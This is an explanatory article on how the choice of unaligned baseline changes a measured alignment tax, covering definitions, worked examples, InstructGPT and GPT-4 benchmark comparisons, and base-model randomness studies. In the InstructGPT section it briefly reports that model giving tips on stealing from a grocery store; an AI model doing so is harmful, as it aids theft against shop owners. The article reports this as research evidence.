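# Choosing the unaligned baseline for measuring an alignment tax

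## What an alignment tax is and why it needs a baseline

An alignment tax is whatever performance, money or time a developer gives up to make an AI system aligned, which roughly means getting it to do what people intend and to avoid causing harm. Researchers try to measure the tax because its size affects whether anyone will use a given alignment method. If the safer version of a product is noticeably worse or takes longer to release, a company under competitive pressure has a reason to sell the less safe one.

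An alignment tax is a difference between two systems, the aligned one and a less aligned or unaligned one that serves as the baseline, so an evaluator can't measure it from the aligned system alone. But "the unaligned version" rarely refers to a single system. Developers build a modern assistant in stages, and an evaluator could use the system from almost any stage as the baseline.

### How developers make an assistant

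The first stage is pretraining, in which developers gather and filter an enormous body of text and train a model to predict each next piece of it from what came before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that this takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a "base model", a term that *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) uses only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that a base model can do very little on command with the large amount of information it has absorbed. Given a question, it may write five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

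Post-training is everything developers do to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) after that. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests by training it on example requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning often follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. A newer variant replaces human preferences with a mechanical check, such as whether a piece of code runs or a sum is correct. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training and go straight from instruction tuning to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. So there is no standard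 pipeline from which to take a standard baseline.

Safety training is meant to make the model refuse or avoid harmful behaviour. It uses much the same methods as the usefulness training, but with different data. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using supervised training on examples, preference-based methods, or one followed by the other. Because the methods are shared, a developer can mix the safety examples into the instruction and preference data. In that case, no saved copy of the model has the usefulness training without the safety training.

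Finally, developers add the parts of the product that are outside the model's weights. They connect the model to a chat interface, web access and other tools, and they add safeguards, such as a classifier that detects and blocks harmful requests or answers. Some systems send a flagged request to another, usually weaker, model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. Users interact with the whole system, and its score on a test can differ from the score of the model alone.

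The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these steps often overlap and repeat, and that developers keep updating a system after release. Safety work can also start before pretraining, when developers remove dangerous material from the training text, so even a raw pretrained model may not be wholly free of alignment measures.

### The definition and its sign

Let Φ be the score on some stated test, with higher scores better. Then

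alignment tax = Φ(baseline) − Φ(aligned).

The tax is positive when the aligned system scores lower than the baseline and negative when it scores higher. Researchers sometimes call a negative tax an alignment bonus. If the two systems score the same, alignment sacrifices no performance on that test. If the aligned system scores zero, the tax equals Φ(baseline).

Sun and colleagues use this convention, defining the tax as the pretrained model's score on a general evaluation suite minus the safety-trained model's score on the same suite. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) also subtracts post-trained accuracy from base accuracy, for six model families. Averaged over 101 languages, the tax ranged from about 1 percentage point for Qwen 3.5 to about 9.5 for Gemma 4.

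A small invented case shows how much hangs on the first term. Suppose a developer sets three versions of one model the same 100 school mathematics questions:

| Version | Correct answers | Tax on the aligned model against this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 55 | 55 − 74 = −19 |
| Helpful-only model (follows instructions, no safety training) | 78 | 78 − 74 = +4 |
| Aligned model | 74 | |

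The aligned model scores 19 points higher than the raw pretrained model but 4 points lower than the helpful-only model, so alignment shows a bonus or a tax depending on the baseline. The raw model lost many of its points by failing to answer in a usable form, and the first comparison therefore counts all the effects of instruction tuning as effects of alignment. The second comparison excludes those effects because both models were instruction-tuned.

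In general, changing the baseline from A to B changes the tax by Φ(B) − Φ(A), which does not depend on the aligned system. The tax measured across several stages is the sum of the taxes for each stage. In the example, the step from raw to helpful-only contributes 55 − 78 = −23 and the step from helpful-only to aligned contributes 78 − 74 = +4, for a total of −19. A large gain at one stage can therefore hide a loss at another. Someone who reports only the total may conclude that safety training did not reduce performance, when it lowered the score by four questions in a hundred.

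It is easy to use the wrong baseline even when a formula specifies the right one. Sun and colleagues define the baseline as a model trained only on next-word prediction. Their experiments, however, apply safety training to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. The experiments therefore measure the loss from an instruction-tuned starting point, which may be far from the difference that the definition describes.

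A tax calculation can also use the baseline twice, first to measure the drop in score and then to scale it. The multilingual test in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* has a chance level of 50%, and in the languages with the least training data the base models already scored close to that, so their scores had little room to fall. The paper therefore also reports the tax as a share of the baseline's margin above chance. When the baseline is weak, this share can look large even though the raw tax looks small. A two-point fall from 54% is half of the margin, while the same fall from 90% is a twentieth.

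A difference in scores also does not show what caused it. Sun and colleagues focus on one mechanism, in which safety training changes the same directions in the model's weights that support its general abilities. They list several other possible causes of the drop, including the choice of data, badly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of the benchmark.

### Performance, development and time

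Lower scores are only one kind of alignment tax. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, described three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, and the choice of baseline matters for each.

The formula covers performance taxes, which are drops in some capability relative to an unaligned baseline. Leike also suggests expressing a performance tax as the extra computation the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to match the baseline's score. If it must always generate two answers and keep the better one, its computation doubles and the tax is 100%. (Leike's other example, taking the best of four answers on a tenth of all tasks, comes to 40% in the post. Counting only the additional answers, as the first example does, gives 30%.) If the baseline is weak enough, the aligned model already exceeds its score, and there is no extra computation to measure.

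A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computation, and pay for the people who supply feedback. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following successor to its GPT-3 model, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. That whole sum counts as a tax only if OpenAI's alternative was to sell raw GPT-3. If the alternative was a helpful assistant without the safety work, OpenAI would still have needed code for RLHF and people to rate answers, so the tax would exclude those expenses. The percentage also depends on the size of the original model. Leike thought a model ten times larger would have taken a similar amount of alignment effort. If it also cost ten times as much to develop, the same alignment spending would be 0.5–2% of its development cost, although Leike expected companies in practice to spend more on aligning their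 more expensive models.

The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. OpenAI took about nine months to do this for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, reusing existing code and data had cut this to about three months for what he called a pretty good model. Measuring from the end of pretraining implies a comparison with a developer who releases the raw model that same day, but that product would probably have few customers now. Even a developer who cared nothing for safety would spend part of those three months teaching the model to answer questions, so the delay is shorter when measured against that developer.

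### Where the term came from

The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that aligning an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, would take extra code and testing and would rule out some shortcuts. He published the argument on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He compared a careful project with one that cut every possible corner, but did not call the added time a tax.

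Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. In the talk, Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. It appeared online the following April as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), so many people date the talk to 2020. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The baseline here is whatever a developer could have had without insisting on alignment. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano was describing two existing models that someone could test.

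Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, brought the term into experiments on language models. They wanted to check whether aligned models might be weaker than "raw or unaligned models". Their alignment method was mostly a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaves well, so they could run the same model on the same test with and without the prompt. They discussed the results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On coding tests, the prompt hurt their small models (a tax) and helped their largest ones (a bonus).

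In the same paper, Askell and colleagues call a system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, a definition that still causes confusion about baselines. Under this definition, teaching a model to follow instructions is alignment work, and any resulting gain in scores counts as an alignment bonus. Other people use "alignment" more narrowly, for the training that stops a model doing harm. They consider instruction tuning ordinary product development, so they think the baseline should include it. Two evaluators can therefore agree on every score in the table above and still disagree about whether there is an alignment tax, because they count different training as alignment.

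### The candidate baselines

Six baselines come up repeatedly, some in experiments and some mainly in arguments about policy and competition. Not every model has all six, and outsiders often cannot tell which ones it has because developers publish only part of how they build and safeguard their systems.

- The raw pretrained model is the model as it stands after pretraining, before any training to follow instructions or behave safely.
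- A helpful-only model has had the training to follow instructions, with the safety training left out.
- The starting checkpoint is the saved version of the model from which a given stage of training, such as safety training, begins.
- The same weights without safeguards are the deployed model with its classifiers, filters and fallback switched off.
- A hypothetical system built only for capability is what the developer could have made with the same resources by ignoring alignment from the outset.
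- A competitor's product is the less restricted system that a customer could actually buy or download instead.

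## Matching the baseline to the question

An evaluator should begin with the decision the estimate will inform. A research team choosing a training method needs a different comparison from a sales department worried about losing customers, even when both are evaluating the same model. Choosing the baseline before running any tests also helps, because a developer who already has the scores can pick whichever baseline makes the tax look smallest.

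We can extend the earlier invented example to show how far apart the answers can be. The developer's aligned model answered 74 of 100 mathematics questions correctly. After another round of safety training by a new method, it answers 73 correctly. The developer then adds a filter that wrongly blocks two questions the model would have got right, so the finished product scores 71. A competitor's product scores 70. The developer's engineers guess that they could have reached 82 with the same money and computers if they had ignored alignment from the start.

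| Question | Baseline | Tax in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new training method damage the model? | Starting checkpoint | 74 − 73 = 1 |
| What does safety training cost a useful assistant? | Helpful-only model | 78 − 73 = 5 |
| What do users lose to the filter? | The same system without the filter | 73 − 71 = 2 |
| Will customers leave? | Competitor's product | 70 − 71 = −1 |
| Can aligned AI stay competitive at all? | Best unaligned system from the same resources | 82 − 71 = 11 |

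All five figures are correct. They run from a small bonus to a tax of 11 points, and the developer has only one product.

### Why each question needs its own baseline

To measure what a training method changed, a team should compare two models that share everything that came before it. The starting checkpoint meets this condition as a baseline. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) used it in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* to find which preference data do the most harm. Their training method, direct preference optimisation, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a second model to predict preferences. They sorted the pairs into buckets, partly by how strongly the starting model already favoured one answer over the other, and measured the effect of each bucket. Pairs on which the model had little preference lowered its average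 score on general tests by 0.08 points. A bucket with stronger existing preferences lowered it by 0.84 points, although both improved alignment by the same amount.

If an evaluator only wants to rank methods that start from the same checkpoint, the baseline cancels out, because the difference between two taxes is the difference between the two final scores. The evaluator still needs the baseline to tell whether either method lowers the score.

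The starting checkpoint is less informative about the total cost of safety. In the example, the checkpoint had already lost four points to an earlier round of safety training, and a comparison that begins there misses them. The helpful-only model brings them back in. (When all the safety training comes last, as a separate stage, the starting checkpoint and the helpful-only model are the same model, and the two questions have the same answer.)

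Using the raw pretrained model as the baseline would cause the opposite error. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike reports that people significantly preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a raw GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, even with worked examples in GPT-3's prompt. He adds that this result does not account for content restrictions and other safety measures, which may impose their own tax. A gain that large from instruction tuning could easily hide such a tax.

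Leike's discussion of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, covers two more of the questions. OpenAI launched it with cautious safety measures that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Leike counts the worse performance on those uses as a performance tax, and the baseline is DALL·E 2 without the measures. He then compares DALL·E 2 with its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted, though he warns that the products also differed in other ways.

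No customer could choose an unrestricted DALL·E 2, so the two rival products were the relevant baselines for judging whether customers would leave. Comparing against the unrestricted model can give the opposite answer, because a filter may make a product much worse for users while leaving it the best one on sale. In the example, the filter lowers the product's score by two points, but the product still beats its competitor by one.

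Leike's argument about markets partly closes this gap by assuming that, on a level playing field, every company has a roughly equally capable pretrained model. A developer's own less aligned model would then be a fair stand-in for a competitor's product. Without that assumption, a rival's lead may come only from a bigger budget or better data. Customers may still leave, but the developer couldn't win them back by cutting its safety work.

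The broadest question is whether aligned AI can compete with unaligned AI at all. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competitiveness in performance, cost and date, and rates a system's performance against the best system competing with it. It draws these distinctions partly to discuss the danger that unaligned AIs will outcompete aligned ones. Current products are a poor guide to that danger because most of their makers also do some alignment work. The baseline has to be the system a developer could build with the same resources by putting everything into capability, so that a difference in budgets isn't counted as part of the alignment tax. The drawback is that nobody can test this hypothetical system, so the 82 in the table is a guess.

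The table lists the raw pretrained model only for training that comes straight after pretraining, but it is also the right baseline for anyone who could use it in place of the tuned model. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) describes such a case, a system for retrieving facts that a model learned in training. The raw version of gemma-3-27b scored 0.880 and the instruction-tuned version 0.59. To check whether the style of prompt explained the gap, the researchers also gave the tuned model the raw model's prompt, and concluded that the tuned model had forgotten facts. They built the final system on the raw model. For a chat product, the same gap would have little relevance, because the raw model isn't a chat product.

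### Published definitions already differ

Definitions of the term use several baselines, some of them barely specified. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the tax as the additional cost of making AI aligned "relative to unaligned AI", which could mean any row of the table. The entry on LessWrong, a related forum, uses the phrase "relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative". The word "building" suggests a developer who hasn't started yet and could make anything, as in the last row.

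Both forums describe two responses that Christiano distinguished, and these need different baselines too. One is to get companies and governments to pay the tax. A company deciding whether to pay will compare the aligned system with the best unaligned system it could have had. The other is to reduce the tax, for instance by finding a low-tax aligned version of an existing algorithm, and the natural baseline is then the unaligned version of that algorithm. Researchers could reduce the tax on one algorithm to zero, but companies would still give up a great deal by using it if the most capable systems ran on another algorithm that nobody knew how to align.

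Askell and colleagues used different baselines for different tests in the same paper. The unprompted model in their coding tests had already had extra training on Python code, so it was not raw in the usual sense, although they wrote of "raw or unaligned models" as though the two were interchangeable. When they asked people to compare models in conversation, they dropped the unprompted model because it would have been very unlikely to keep to a dialogue format. The least prompted model left had one example conversation in its prompt.

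Leike defines performance taxes against "an unaligned baseline" and, a few lines later, against an "unaligned pretrained model". Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) are stricter in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, using "alignment tax" only for the loss of pretrained abilities during the first alignment stage. Their example is a raw Llama-3-8B that is trained on sample conversations to answer requests and then goes through preference training. They treat further training of an already aligned model, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a different problem, a conflict between alignment goals.

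The distinction makes some sense, but under it some real losses don't count as a tax. When Yang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct further on harmlessness data, its score on a safety test rose from 78.07 to 85.43, while the share of its answers free of invented facts fell from 62.17% to 59.00%. Measured from the starting checkpoint, that is a tax of 3.17 percentage points on honesty, though Yang and colleagues would call it a trade-off.

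Their usage would also exclude some work with "alignment tax" in its title, such as Sun and colleagues' experiments, which began from instruction-tuned models. Kim and colleagues describe their reference model as the initial pretrained model before alignment, but they also want to preserve what it learned from earlier training on example answers, so it can't be a raw pretrained model. The name of the model that researchers loaded is a more reliable guide to what a published tax measures than their definition of the baseline.

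*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches the definition to the experiment more closely. It studies reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and defines the "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety alignment. The formula sets the tax to zero whenever the aligned model does better, so applying it to each test and then averaging can overstate the tax. A three-point loss on one test and a three-point gain on another average to zero, but counting the gain as zero gives an average tax of 1.5 points. Even two equally good models rarely tie on a finite test, so counting only the losses will show a tax that doesn't exist.

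*SAVeR²* also contains a second baseline. The method trains on safety and reasoning data together, and at each step the analysis compares the result with what an update on the reasoning data alone would have produced. The choice of baseline can change the measured tax. If a model starts at 70, reaches 72 after joint training, and would have reached 75 with reasoning-only training, there is no tax relative to the starting model but a three-point tax relative to reasoning-only training. A developer who wants to know whether the model got worse needs the starting model as the baseline, while one who wants to know how much improvement was lost by including safety data needs the reasoning-only baseline.

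Some definitions differ in what they count as the tax, as well as in the baseline. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. They name no baseline, and their definition excludes the bonuses that Askell and colleagues measured because it allows only losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts a lost ability as an alignment tax if careful prompting brings it back, and as forgetting if the tuned model fails completely at a task the raw model can do. Yang and colleagues treat forgetting as the tax. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares raw with instruction-tuned models and uses the phrase for a loss of variety in their answers. On 40% of its questions, all ten answers sampled from an aligned model were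 equivalent, so methods that judge a model's uncertainty by how much its answers vary fail on those questions.

### How large a tax is tolerable

The purpose of the estimate also affects how large a tax is acceptable. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He treats the tax as extra computation, so an aligned model with a 10% tax costs about 10% more to run at the same quality. Customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to another company's, and over time many would.

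Leike contrasts this with automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the work of aligning the next generation of AI. These systems have no customers to lose, and their work may be a small part of the total budget. If the work costs a share *w* of the next system's development cost before tax, and the tax is *t*, the total share is *w*(1 + *t*). In his example, the work costs 1% and the tax is 1,000%, so the total is 0.01 × (1 + 10), or 11% of the development cost.

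The contrast is somewhat less extreme than it looks, because the two percentages have different bases. The 1,000% tax adds a sum equal to a tenth of the development budget. A company that paid this while its rivals skipped the work would still be at a noticeable disadvantage in a competitive market. Leike thinks alignment research shouldn't be a competition and that developers should share its results freely. Sharing would reduce the disadvantage, but the argument depends on developers actually doing it.

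Leike adds that the sum works only if the performance tax on the next generation is not much higher than on the current one, since otherwise the taxes would compound. He doesn't explain how, but he most likely means that each aligned generation does the alignment work for its successor, so a heavier tax on one generation makes the next round of work more expensive. If the work before tax stays at 1% of development cost but the tax doubles each generation, the total rises from 11% to 21%, 41% and then 81% in three generations. A single measurement of the tax can't rule this out, so an evaluator who relies on Leike's argument needs estimates from successive generations.

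The compounding problem disappears if researchers need to find only one solution that works for AI systems of any capability. In that case, Leike says, the full cost of finding it, tax included, only has to be less than the money humanity could raise in time. If the work would cost a thousandth of that money before tax, a hundredfold increase would still leave nine-tenths unspent. Leike concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. But if the work costs 1% of development in every generation, a hundredfold increase would cost as much as building the system itself. Delay remains a concern in either case, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research fell behind. Someone assessing an AI system for this use should therefore worry less about its benchmark scores than about how long aligning it takes.

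General thresholds are hard to use for this reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to stop reinforcement learning when the tax exceeds an acceptable level, typically a 2–5% drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This is a sensible warning threshold during training, with the starting checkpoint as the baseline, but it doesn't measure whether customers will accept the resulting model. Comparing it with Leike's 10%, which is a percentage of computation, would require converting the drop in score into extra computation.

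### Whether one standard baseline would be better

Two papers can currently report an "alignment tax" of three points even though the figures measure quite different things. One argument for agreeing on a single baseline is that readers could then compare taxes across papers, and developers couldn't choose whichever comparison flattered them.

But a single standard would answer only one of the questions. If the standard were the starting checkpoint, the developer in the example would report a tax of one point, and a regulator who wanted to know what safety training does to a useful assistant would miss the other four points. If it were the raw pretrained model, which scored 55, the same developer would report a bonus of 18 points, and neither figure would help a company that is losing customers.

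Developers could also use the same name for different baselines. The "starting checkpoint" depends on how a developer divides training into stages, so a developer who spread a five-point loss evenly over five stages could truthfully report a tax of one point for each.

A standard baseline is useful when researchers are studying the same question. Those comparing preference-training methods, for example, could all start from the same public checkpoint and run the same tests, which would make their results directly comparable. When the questions differ, it would help more if developers published the score of every version they tested, so that readers could calculate the difference between the two versions relevant to their decision.

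## Comparing with the raw pretrained model

The raw pretrained model is the most common baseline, largely because it is convenient. Every assistant begins as a raw model, so the developer doesn't need to train anything extra. The two models also share the same architecture, size and pretraining text, so none of these can explain a difference in their scores. Many developers of open-weight models publish both versions, so outsiders can make the comparison too.

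A raw model continues text, but a user who asks for something usually wants an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes samples of this problem in GPT-3. When given a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list, GPT-3 wrote the next step of the recipe, with an oven temperature and a baking time. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story assignments. It could do some of the tasks in the samples, but not dependably. It answered one question about a piece of code only about half the time.

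A raw model's score on a plain instruction depends on whether it has the relevant skill and whether it treats the prompt as a request. Instruction tuning can make a model much more likely to treat prompts as requests without changing its skills. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike describes the tax on usability as strongly negative for most purposes. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, and he thinks they probably still would if OpenAI spent a lot of extra computation on the raw models' answers.

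A bonus of this kind is weak evidence about competitive pressure, because hardly anyone looking for a chat assistant would consider a raw model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) concluded from their tests that there is little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. That may well be true of raw models, but a developer tempted to skip the safety work would still do the instruction tuning.

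### InstructGPT and its five baselines

InstructGPT is an older model but still a useful case because OpenAI compared it with several baselines at once. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on example answers written by the contractors to produce a supervised model. They then applied RLHF, with a reward based on the contractors' rankings of competing answers. To evaluate the result, they asked contractors to compare answers to prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

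| Baseline (all with 175 billion parameters) | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| Supervised model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

The prompt in the second row came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Using this prompt cut InstructGPT's win rate by 14 percentage points. Part of the 85% was therefore due to how poorly a raw model handles a bare instruction, and a longer search might have narrowed the gap further.

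FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks, each phrased as an instruction. GPT-3 models trained on about a million examples from either collection did better than plain GPT-3, but no better than GPT-3 with a good prompt. Ouyang and colleagues blame the choice of tasks. The collections favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

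The test prompts behind these figures came from people who were using earlier versions of InstructGPT, so they may have favored it. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself, and the results changed little.

None of the five comparisons isolates the performance lost to safety training, because InstructGPT had hardly any in today's sense. The 85% mostly measures instruction-following. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. When the researchers asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT offered tips, while GPT-3 only listed more questions of the same sort.

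### What InstructGPT lost on benchmarks

The raw model scored higher than the aligned model on some standard tests. SQuAD tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. DROP asks questions that require counting or arithmetic with details from a paragraph. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, and a fourth test measures translation from French to English. The table shows the largest models' scores from the appendix by Ouyang and colleagues, with plain GPT-3 as the baseline.

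| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | Tax | RLHF with pretraining text | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | No | 64.30 | 43.68 | 20.62 | 59.85 | 4.45 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 69.75 | 51.95 | 17.80 | 69.93 | −0.18 |
| DROP | No | 27.53 | 13.08 | 14.45 | 15.23 | 12.30 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.27 | 27.78 | 7.49 | 33.34 | 1.93 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 3.8 | 80.7 | −2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 3.2 | 82.0 | −2.9 |
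| French to English | No | 38.92 | 24.16 | 14.76 | 34.28 | 4.64 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.93 | 26.58 | 13.35 | 36.76 | 3.17 |

RLHF alone imposed a tax on all four tests. Ouyang and colleagues then removed most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and the model they released as InstructGPT is the mixed version. In simplified form, its training maximised the average of

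reward(answer) − β log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)] + γ log π(pretraining text),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a piece of text and π₀ is the probability that the supervised model gives to it. The β term penalises the model for drifting away from the supervised model. The γ term rewards it for continuing to predict pretraining text well, and setting γ to zero gives RLHF alone. A value of 27.8 worked for all three sizes of model that the researchers trained.

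A stronger β penalty was not an adequate substitute. In experiments on the smallest model, even raising β to 100 times its usual value did not fully restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve skills that those prompts never use.

Adding pretraining text made little difference to the contractors' preferences, but it doubled the training time. Even so, reinforcement learning for the largest model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is one day at a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI had in effect removed most of a performance tax by accepting a development tax of under 2% of the original computation.

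The largest remaining tax was 12.30 points, on DROP without examples in the prompt. The supervised model scored only 15.79 on that test, so most of the loss had probably happened before reinforcement learning began. The comparison is inexact because reinforcement learning started from a different version, with less training on the contractors' answers and some pretraining text mixed in. With examples in the prompt, the tax fell below two points, which suggests that InstructGPT had kept most of the skill but had stopped answering in the expected form. The score measures overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that replies in full sentences can lose points for the extra words.

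The paper's discussion lists SQuAD among the tests on which InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3, but the appendix scores show this only for prompts without examples. The appendix also contains large gains. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25.1% for GPT-3 to 68.9% for InstructGPT. The sign of the tax depends on the test as well as on the baseline. (Nobody should calculate a tax from the two rows on summarisation, which are identical for every model and probably contain a copying error.)

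### Larger models and smaller taxes

The InstructGPT results left open whether the alignment tax would be larger or smaller for bigger models. Askell and colleagues had already found some evidence that it would be smaller, at least for the mild alignment that comes from a prompt. On their coding tests, the prompt raised scores for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores at every size.

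The same weights produced both scores in each of these comparisons, so the losses can't be due to forgetting. Askell and colleagues thought the long prompt confused the small models. They also found that changes to Lambada's formatting, which most readers would never notice, affected the scores far more than the alignment prompt did.

Bai and colleagues tested RLHF on models of up to 52 billion parameters and saw much the same pattern. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. With no examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the accuracy of the small models and raised that of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter ones. With examples in the prompt, the large models scored about the same before and after RLHF, except on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the raw models still scored higher. In the 2026 result, gemma-3-27b also recalled facts better in its raw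 form.

Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF compromises the abilities of large models and answered with "an almost-categorical no". Most of their tests support that answer. RLHF models even scored higher than the raw models, but this bonus disappeared when the prompt included examples, which show a raw model what sort of answer to give. So RLHF had probably made the models' abilities easier to use without adding much to them.

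Their programming results fit this explanation. They applied RLHF to models that had already had extra training on Python, and for the largest model they tried ten combinations of sampling settings and kept the best score for each version. The RLHF version still scored higher. But when they gave the model without RLHF a prompt with a couple of code examples, it did slightly better than the RLHF version, so changing the baseline's prompt turned a small alignment bonus into a small tax.

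Bai and colleagues also acknowledge two weaknesses in the finding that the alignment tax is larger for small models. They collected the human feedback using 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models best. Their format for multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. How much the tax shrinks with size is therefore uncertain, but an evaluator still shouldn't extrapolate from a small model to a large one.

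OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared raw GPT-4, then a frontier model, with its RLHF version. On the multiple-choice questions in a set of professional and academic exams, the raw model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%, an alignment bonus of 0.3 points. The prompts included worked examples, which removed much of the raw model's usual disadvantage. OpenAI had no equally fair way to compare essays and other written answers, because its method for collecting them favoured a model that could follow instructions.

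On other measures, the same two models were further apart. Raw GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and RLHF then improved its score considerably. On a sample of MMLU questions, however, post-training made GPT-4's calibration significantly worse. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. The raw model came close to this. Depending on the measure, an evaluator could truthfully report a bonus, almost no effect or a tax.

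Readers can also miscalculate the tax from the figures in OpenAI's report, because the exam results come from the RLHF model but the scores on standard benchmarks, including 86.4% on MMLU, come from the raw model. A reader who takes the 86.4% as the aligned model's score would be comparing the raw model with itself.

### Tasks on which raw models still win

Raw models have an advantage on several tasks that depend on how a model spreads its probability over all the possible answers, such as calibration. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs in human writing. RLHF rewards it for answers that score well, which it can achieve by giving one good answer every time.

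The mathematics of RLHF shows how strong this effect can be. If training with the β penalty ran all the way to its optimum, the new probability of an answer x would be

π\*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀ is the model that the penalty holds it close to and r is the reward. Suppose π₀ is equally likely to give either of two answers and one of them earns 0.1 more reward. With β at 0.02, which is in the range that worked best for InstructGPT, the better answer becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. An even split has become 99.3% to 0.7% because of a slight preference. Actual training stops short of the optimum but pushes in the same direction.

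*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the raw Llama 3.1 model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions (one from its developer, Meta, and three from Tulu, a public set of training recipes). When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all the models favoured 7 to some extent, but the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the raw model's. Meta's version answered 7 most of the time.

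The models also played rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to each model's probabilities and chose the move most likely to beat it. A player who picks at random breaks even against this program. Out of every 100 rounds, the raw 70-billion-parameter model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's post-trained version lost about 50 more, so the tax was 35 points. In a hiding game against a similar opponent, the tax was 89 points. Most real opponents can't access a model's probabilities, so these figures are closer to worst cases than to typical losses.

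The kind of post-training also mattered. A Tulu version with only supervised training lost 21 more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than it won, a tax of just over 6 points. The two Tulu versions that also had preference training each lost about 34 more than they won. This is consistent with preference training being what concentrates the probabilities, although the supervised version still had a tax of about 45 points in the hiding game.

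One of the tests gave the opposite result. When West and Potts asked the 70-billion-parameter models for ten random numbers in a row, all three Tulu versions used the eleven possible numbers more evenly than the raw model did, because they avoided repeats. A truly random sequence of that length most often contains three repeated numbers. The raw model's sequences also most often contained three, while the post-trained models' most often contained none. Measuring only evenness would therefore have shown an alignment bonus, even though the post-trained models were less random.

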